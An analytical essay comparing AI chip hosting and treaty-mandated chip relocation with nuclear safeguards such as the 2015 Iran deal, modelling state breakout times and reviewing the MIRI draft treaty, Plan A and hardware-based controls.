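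Before the deal, the US government put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. John Kerry, the secretary of state, said the shipment alone more than tripled it and the full deal would bring it to at least a year. The rest of the increase came mainly from limits on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran had about 19,000 installed, of which about 10,000 were running, and the deal let it enrich with 5,060. Iran put most of the others into storage under IAEA monitoring, stopped enriching at its underground plant at Fordow and disabled a reactor that could have made plutonium.

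A rough calculation shows how the two measures worked together. Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units from natural uranium, but only about 1,500 from a large stock of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, because most of the work is already done. Each of Iran's older centrifuges did about 0.9 units a year.

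| | 10,000 centrifuges | 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched stock stays in Iran | 2 months | 4 months |
| Enriched stock goes to Russia | 7 months | 13 months |

The 300 kg of uranium that Iran could keep brings the last figure down to about a year. Neither measure alone would have made breakout take that long. In terms of the formula for AI breakout, shipping out uranium raised C (the work still to do), and storing centrifuges lowered N (the number of machines available to do it).

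The United States left the deal in May 2018 and brought back its sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then exceeded them one by one. Its stockpile of enriched uranium passed 300 kg in July 2019. Iran reached 20 percent enrichment in January 2021, then stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and reached 60 percent that April. By 2024 American officials estimated breakout at one or two weeks. The uranium sent to Russia stayed there, but Iran used the centrifuges and expertise it still had to produce more.

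Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. The strikes did enormous damage, but inspectors have not been back to those sites since, so no one outside Iran can verify what is left. The IAEA's last figure is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Its guidelines call for checking such material every month, but it has not done so for well over a year. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency also doesn't know the exact location of another enrichment plant, which Iran declared the day before the bombing began.

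Russia's ambassador in Tehran said in November 2026 that Russia would still take the uranium, according to RT's *Россия сохранила предложение вывезти высокообогащённый уран из Ирана* (2026). The same month, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that it would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Iran's refusal is hardly surprising, since it gave up its stock before and the sanctions still came back in 2018. A country that sends its chips abroad under a treaty would face the same risk, and would want something it could take back if the other side withdrew.

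### Where the comparison with chips holds

Few countries could sell reactors in the 1950s, and even fewer firms can make advanced AI chips now, so in both cases buyers have accepted inspections they would otherwise refuse. American leverage may well be stronger over chips than it was over nuclear supply, given the early glut of nuclear material, but it could fade in the same way. Russia and China now dominate the reactor market, and one argument for the softer Saudi terms was that the kingdom would otherwise buy from them. If Huawei's output grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, chip hosts could use the same argument by about 2030.

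Inspectors can also count chips, as they count fuel assemblies.

Nuclear technology and AI chips both have peaceful and dangerous uses, but the similarity is limited because no reading from a chip shows how close its user is to building a prohibited model. With uranium, inspectors can measure enrichment to see how far the material is from weapons grade. The fuel now in use at Bushehr is enriched to 4.5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent.

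### Where it fails

Guarding a reactor protects against misuse as well as theft, because someone in Shenzhen could not get plutonium from a reactor in Abu Dhabi unless material was carried out of the building. The output of AI chips can be sent over a network, so an agreement on where the chips are located determines much less about who benefits from them.

Chips also become obsolete much faster than reactors. A reactor runs for 40 years or more, and the UAE agreement has a term of 30 years. Europe's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took six years to negotiate and bring into force, but the delay did little harm because the plants had changed little in that time. Six years from now, most of the chips in today's data centres will be obsolete. Negotiators of a chip agreement would have to write limits that adjust to new hardware, or finish much faster than the nuclear negotiators did. Rapid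 obsolescence does reduce the harm from a seizure, because seized chips lose value every year, whereas Iran's uranium remains usable.

A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so its supplier can regularly ask for an inspection before providing more. A chip needs only electricity, which gives its supplier no such opportunity, and it leaves no dangerous spent fuel to collect. Offline licensing would create a similar opportunity by requiring permissions that the supplier must keep renewing. A lease would be the closest equivalent to the Bushehr return clause, provided that the operator sent the old chips back.

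The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weakest for model weights. In the breakout formula, chips correspond to centrifuges, although people often compare them with uranium. Weights correspond to enriched uranium, because they store work already done. In 2015 Iran shipped enriched uranium to Russia and kept its spare centrifuges at home in monitored storage. Moving chips to another country instead sends away the equivalent of the centrifuges, and a government that gave up every chip could still keep a copy of its best model on a few disks. The IAEA could weigh the shipment to Russia and know that this uranium was no longer in Iran, but there is no comparable way to check that a government has kept no copy of a file.

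## What would turn hosting into relocation under a treaty

Hosting would become relocation under a treaty if an international agreement required a state to keep some of its chips outside its territory. No state has such a duty today. American companies put chips in Abu Dhabi because they want the electricity, the customers or the investment, and they could put the next batch in Ohio instead.

### What treaty proposals ask for

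*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further than other draft treaties towards gathering chips in known places. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than humans, published it in November 2025.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
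| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together or on one network | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

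If the recent trend has held, the largest training runs of late 2026 use about 5,000 times the banned amount. The drafters set the limits this low partly because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability each year to about a third of what it was the year before. They chose 16 chips because a set that small would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, and because very few individuals own that many.

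Each member would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and put them in facilities it had declared to a new international body. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would be monitored from the first day but would not have to move or change owners. Smaller clusters would have to move into larger buildings, and their owners would use them over a network, as cloud customers already do. Almost all of these moves would be within the same country.

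Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared sites. Members could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious building, up to 20 times a year in any one country, and the government there would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But every member of the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve such an inspection, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, although a refusal would alarm the other.

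Under the MIRI draft, the council could order a member that broke the rules to give up AI hardware. A member leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to send its clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. This asks a lot of a government when it is least willing to cooperate. One that wanted to break out would probably skip the notice, or spend the 12 months training its model. The drafters mention a possible remedy in one sentence but leave it out of the treaty text. Members could put key AI infrastructure in third countries from the start, where others could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

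*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, and only the MIRI draft even gathers chips into monitored facilities. The nearest proposal from 2026 is Plan A, in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote parts of the plan, the two countries would move nearly all AI chips to licensed data centres called whitesites, and each would send auditors to the other's sites. The planners think the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Other countries that followed the rules would get data centres on their own territory as a reward for joining, not as a way to keep chips out of their owners' reach.

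Most proposals for joint custody are on a smaller scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a data centre that rival states both trust, possibly a new one in a neutral country, where inspectors would repeat parts of declared training runs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that verification built around such a centre could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. The main difficulty is trusting the hardware. Either side might suspect that someone in the supply chain, from Nvidia to the memory maker Micron, had hidden a back door in the chips, and ruling this out could take years of joint work. A checking centre needs few chips, though, so it would be a good place to practise joint custody before anyone tried it on a commercial campus.

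*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts from export controls instead. Its "Secure Chips Agreement" would stop a country from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This is probably the shortest route from today's hosting terms to a treaty, because it keeps the supplier's leverage but replaces the supplier's judgement with the agency's certification. However, the paper also suggests the United States and its allies could train frontier AI together, so hosts would accept much tighter limits than the supplier.

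### Hosting compared with the MIRI draft

| Question | Hosting in the Gulf today | The MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms? | The US government; sellers and tenants add their own | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Do the terms limit the supplier's own AI? | No | Yes, by the same rules as everyone else's |
| Who inspects? | US officials and private firms | An international body, with American and Chinese inspectors |
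| What use is forbidden? | Mainly use by or for certain Chinese parties | Training above the limits, and research that would advance superintelligence |
| Who can withdraw? | The United States can stop deliveries; the host can break off and has no general duty to return chips | Any member, after 12 months' notice and the surrender of its clusters |
| What does the host gain? | Chips, investment and tenants | The right to own and use monitored chips, which non-members lose |

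The published hosting terms protect the United States against China but give China no protection against the United States. OpenAI could train a model with 10^28 operations in Abu Dhabi without breaking these terms, provided no forbidden party was involved. The first phase of Stargate UAE would exceed the MIRI draft's limit for a single training run after about four hours.

China therefore has no reason to help enforce the present terms, and some reason to undermine them. Strengthening them wouldn't change this, because American laboratories could still train whatever they liked in the Gulf even if BIS counted every chip there daily and caught every smuggler.

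The inspectors also answer to one side. According to *Verifying The Stack* (2026), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, the US Commerce Department approved the firm as security consultant for a set of AI chips at KAUST, a Saudi university. Even if a private firm does this work very well, Beijing would be very unlikely to accept its word.

### Converting one site

Suppose the United States, China and the UAE agreed to turn the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE into a treaty site. The buildings are finished, but most of the roughly 70,000 chips apparently haven't been installed yet, so inspectors could watch them arrive.

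The three governments would first need a declared inventory, and much of the information for it already exists. Nvidia knows what it shipped, and Blackwell chips can prove their identity with a signature. But China can't see the records, which Nvidia and BIS hold. The MIRI draft would require a register of each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The owner's government would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before any chip moved. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so a host couldn't hide a theft by reporting that the missing chips were destroyed in an air raid.

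Inspectors from both rivals would be much harder to arrange. BIS has an officer in the UAE, and G42 has promised American officials a live view of its clusters, but there is no role for a Chinese inspector. The United States would worry about letting one near OpenAI's model weights. American law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, so the operator might need a BIS licence to explain to a Chinese inspector how the machines work. The MIRI draft would forbid inspectors reviewing a training run to carry storage devices out of the building, and would allow more cameras and fewer visits at sensitive sites.

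Chinese companies have used American hardware at foreign sites before. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips at a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But a treaty inspector would have to check every other user's jobs, which a tenant cannot see.

The site would also need a rule on permitted work, which the hosting terms lack. The simplest version would let the site run finished models but not train new ones. Inspectors could enforce part of this by removing the fast links between racks. Each GB300 rack holds 72 chips, enough to run a model with a trillion weights, so racks that serve users don't need those links. Without them, a single rack would take about five months to pass 10^24 operations. Some training would still be possible, because most chips in reinforcement learning generate text, and separate racks can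 do that without fast links. Under this rule, OpenAI would also lose one of its main reasons to rent the site.

Shared control of access means that no government could start or stop the machines alone. No hosting arrangement today requires the consent of two rival states. Offline licences could add this requirement if the chips ran only with signatures from several governments. If the United States, China and the UAE all had to sign, any of the three could shut down a commercial site during an unrelated dispute. If two signatures were enough, the United States and the UAE could outvote China.

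The MIRI agreement cites an estimate that chip controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, shared control would have to be physical. Gathering the chips in one building helps because an operator can then cut the power to all of them from a single point, as *How to Catch a GPU* points out. Each side could station an inspector there.

Finally, a treaty would need a rule for returning the chips, which the July 2026 rule for the UAE lacks. A state asked to send chips abroad would want to know what would happen to them if the treaty collapsed. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium under the 2015 nuclear deal, and the United States withdrew in 2018. But an easy return would defeat the purpose, since the owner could demand its chips back and then break out of the treaty's limits. Paying the owner for the chips might work better. Chips lose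 value so quickly that an owner might prefer the money, and turning the money into a working data centre would take time.

### Moving nine million chips abroad

The hypothetical treaty used in the earlier estimate for the United States caps each state at 1 million H100-equivalents at home and bans any model that takes 10^28 operations or more to develop. In this example, a state has 10 million H100-equivalents and must deal with the 9 million above the cap. A stock of that size is large but realistic, since Nvidia will make the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026.

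As before, the million chips at home would need 292 days for the forbidden model, so the whole job takes 292 million chip-days. If the other 9 million chips join in on day d, and the job isn't finished by then, it ends on day T, where

T + 9 × (T − d) = 292

and therefore

T = (292 + 9d) / 10

The starting dates in the table are assumptions.

| What happens to the 9 million surplus chips | Day they start work | Total time |
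|---|---|---|
| Abroad, and the host allows remote access throughout | 0 | 29 days |
| Switched off at home; the state breaks the seals and restarts them | 14 | 42 days |
| Abroad; the state's troops seize the sites and run the chips there | 30 | 56 days |
| Abroad; troops bring the chips back to empty halls that still have power | 90 | 110 days |
| Abroad; troops bring the chips back, but the state must build new halls | After a year | 292 days |
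| Abroad, and the host refuses access from the first day | Never | 292 days |

A treaty that moves chips abroad lengthens the owner's breakout time only if the owner also loses remote access to them. If remote access continues, the state breaks out 13 days sooner than if it had locked the chips away at home, because chips that serve customers abroad are already running.

The host also has to act quickly. If it cuts access after h days, before the job is finished, the total is 292 − 9h days. With so many chips abroad, each day of delay saves the owner nine days, so the total falls to 229 days if the host waits one week and 103 if it waits three. Governments rarely decide to confront a great power within a week, so a treaty would do better to make the chips stop working unless all sides keep renewing permission.

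Forcible recovery could still work if the old data halls are standing. Even if the host wrecked half the chips before the troops arrived, the state would finish in 127 days with the rest. A treaty would therefore have to cover the empty halls and their power supply as well as the chips. A peaceful return would need limits too. Even if the host sent the chips back evenly over three years, the state could cut the total time from 292 days to about 171 by putting each chip to work on arrival, though others would at least have months of warning.

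A cheaper option is for the state to switch its chips off and send only the network switches and some of the power equipment abroad. If replacing these took six months, breakout would take 191 days. That is shorter than with a reliable host, but the chips would stay at home, and the country storing the parts couldn't train anything with them.

These results depend on the forbidden model being very large. At a limit of 10^26 operations, the million chips at home would finish in three days, so the location of the other 9 million would hardly matter. At the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24, they would finish in 42 minutes. To keep the computing time at 292 days, the state could have only 10,000 unmonitored chips at home under the 10^26 limit, and 100 under the 10^24 limit. Better algorithms would also shorten the time if the treaty bans a capability instead of an amount of computation. If the computation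 needed falls to a third each year, the 292 days become 97 after one year and 32 after two.

New chips would also undo the relocation. At its current rate of production, Nvidia could replace the whole surplus in under five months. The MIRI draft would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. A relocation treaty would need a similar rule or would have to send most new chips abroad too.

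Hidden chips are less of a threat on this scale. If the state concealed 1.5 percent of its original 10 million chips, the share that Plan A estimates would escape tracing, it would have another 150,000. Adding these would cut the time from 292 days to 254. Alone, they would take more than five years.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the treaty could move the danger to another country, because the chips have to go somewhere. A single host that seized all 9 million chips could do the forbidden computing in about 32 days once it had them working. Even without seizing them, that host could ask for almost any favour in return for keeping its promises.

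Spreading the chips across several hosts would help. If nine hosts held a million each and had no chips of their own, none would be closer to breakout than the original owner. But the treaty would then need nine sets of guards and inspectors, and nine governments willing to defy the owner but unwilling to help its rival. Splitting control between the host and the treaty body is probably better. The host would have the building and the treaty body would sign the licences, so neither the host seizing the chips nor the owner logging in would be enough to control them. This depends on chip controls that nobody has yet shown can withstand a state with its own electronics laboratories.

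Theft of model weights is harder to guard against. Plan A's data centres would have such slow connections to the outside that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. This could work for a closed research site, but not for one that serves the public. For copying out a 2-terabyte model to take ten years, the connection could carry only about 6 kilobytes a second, or some 1,600 tokens of text, which is enough for about thirty AI agents. A relocated site that relied on income from customers would need a much faster connection, so its tenants would have to keep their best models elsewhere or rely on encryption.

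War would mainly hurt the chips' owner. If missiles destroyed the chips abroad, the owner's breakout time would still be 292 days, so the treaty's limit would still hold. But the owner would lose a fortune and might suspect that its rival had chosen the host with this in mind. Nobody would agree to such a treaty without a promise of compensation. The Gulf would also be a poor location after the attacks of 2026. The MIRI agreement, like Hendrycks and colleagues, counts such vulnerability as a deterrent to breakout.

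The cost would be very large. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, nine million would be worth some $280 billion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. If moving the chips kept them idle for six months of a four-year working life, the lost use alone would cost $35 billion. With hardware like that planned for Stargate UAE, nine million H100-equivalents would fill roughly 50,000 racks and need 7 to 10 gigawatts of power, compared with the 5 gigawatts planned for the entire Abu Dhabi campus.

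Relocating the chips is worthwhile only if someone keeps using them. Storing them abroad without power would avoid most of the construction, but they would grow obsolete without doing any useful work, and the owner might as well destroy them. Destruction keeps breakout time at 292 days without relying on a host, and it leaves nothing to steal or recapture.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building the rules into the chips instead of moving them. A chip might, for example, block the training of a model beyond a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. Most chips could then stay in their home countries with little inspection beyond checks for tampering. If the treaty collapsed, the chips would still enforce the old rules, and a country that could make its own chips would need time to produce unrestricted ones. This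 approach would achieve most of what relocation is meant to achieve at much lower cost, but it needs new or modified hardware, whereas relocation could start with existing chips.

Many countries might also resent a system that the United States and China ran between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that some governments already see proposals to control computing power as "AI protectionism", and that countries with few chips have little influence over such schemes. Relocation could give some of these countries more influence, because they would host data centers that both powers cared about, but it would not help countries that neither power trusted with the chips.

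The treaty wouldn't need every country to join. MIRI argues that a coalition could hold back outsiders if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The United States and its partners already control most of these, which is why they can set hosting terms today. They could offer China a say in those terms, but to get China to accept limits, they would have to accept limits on their own laboratories, which no hosting agreement has required so far.
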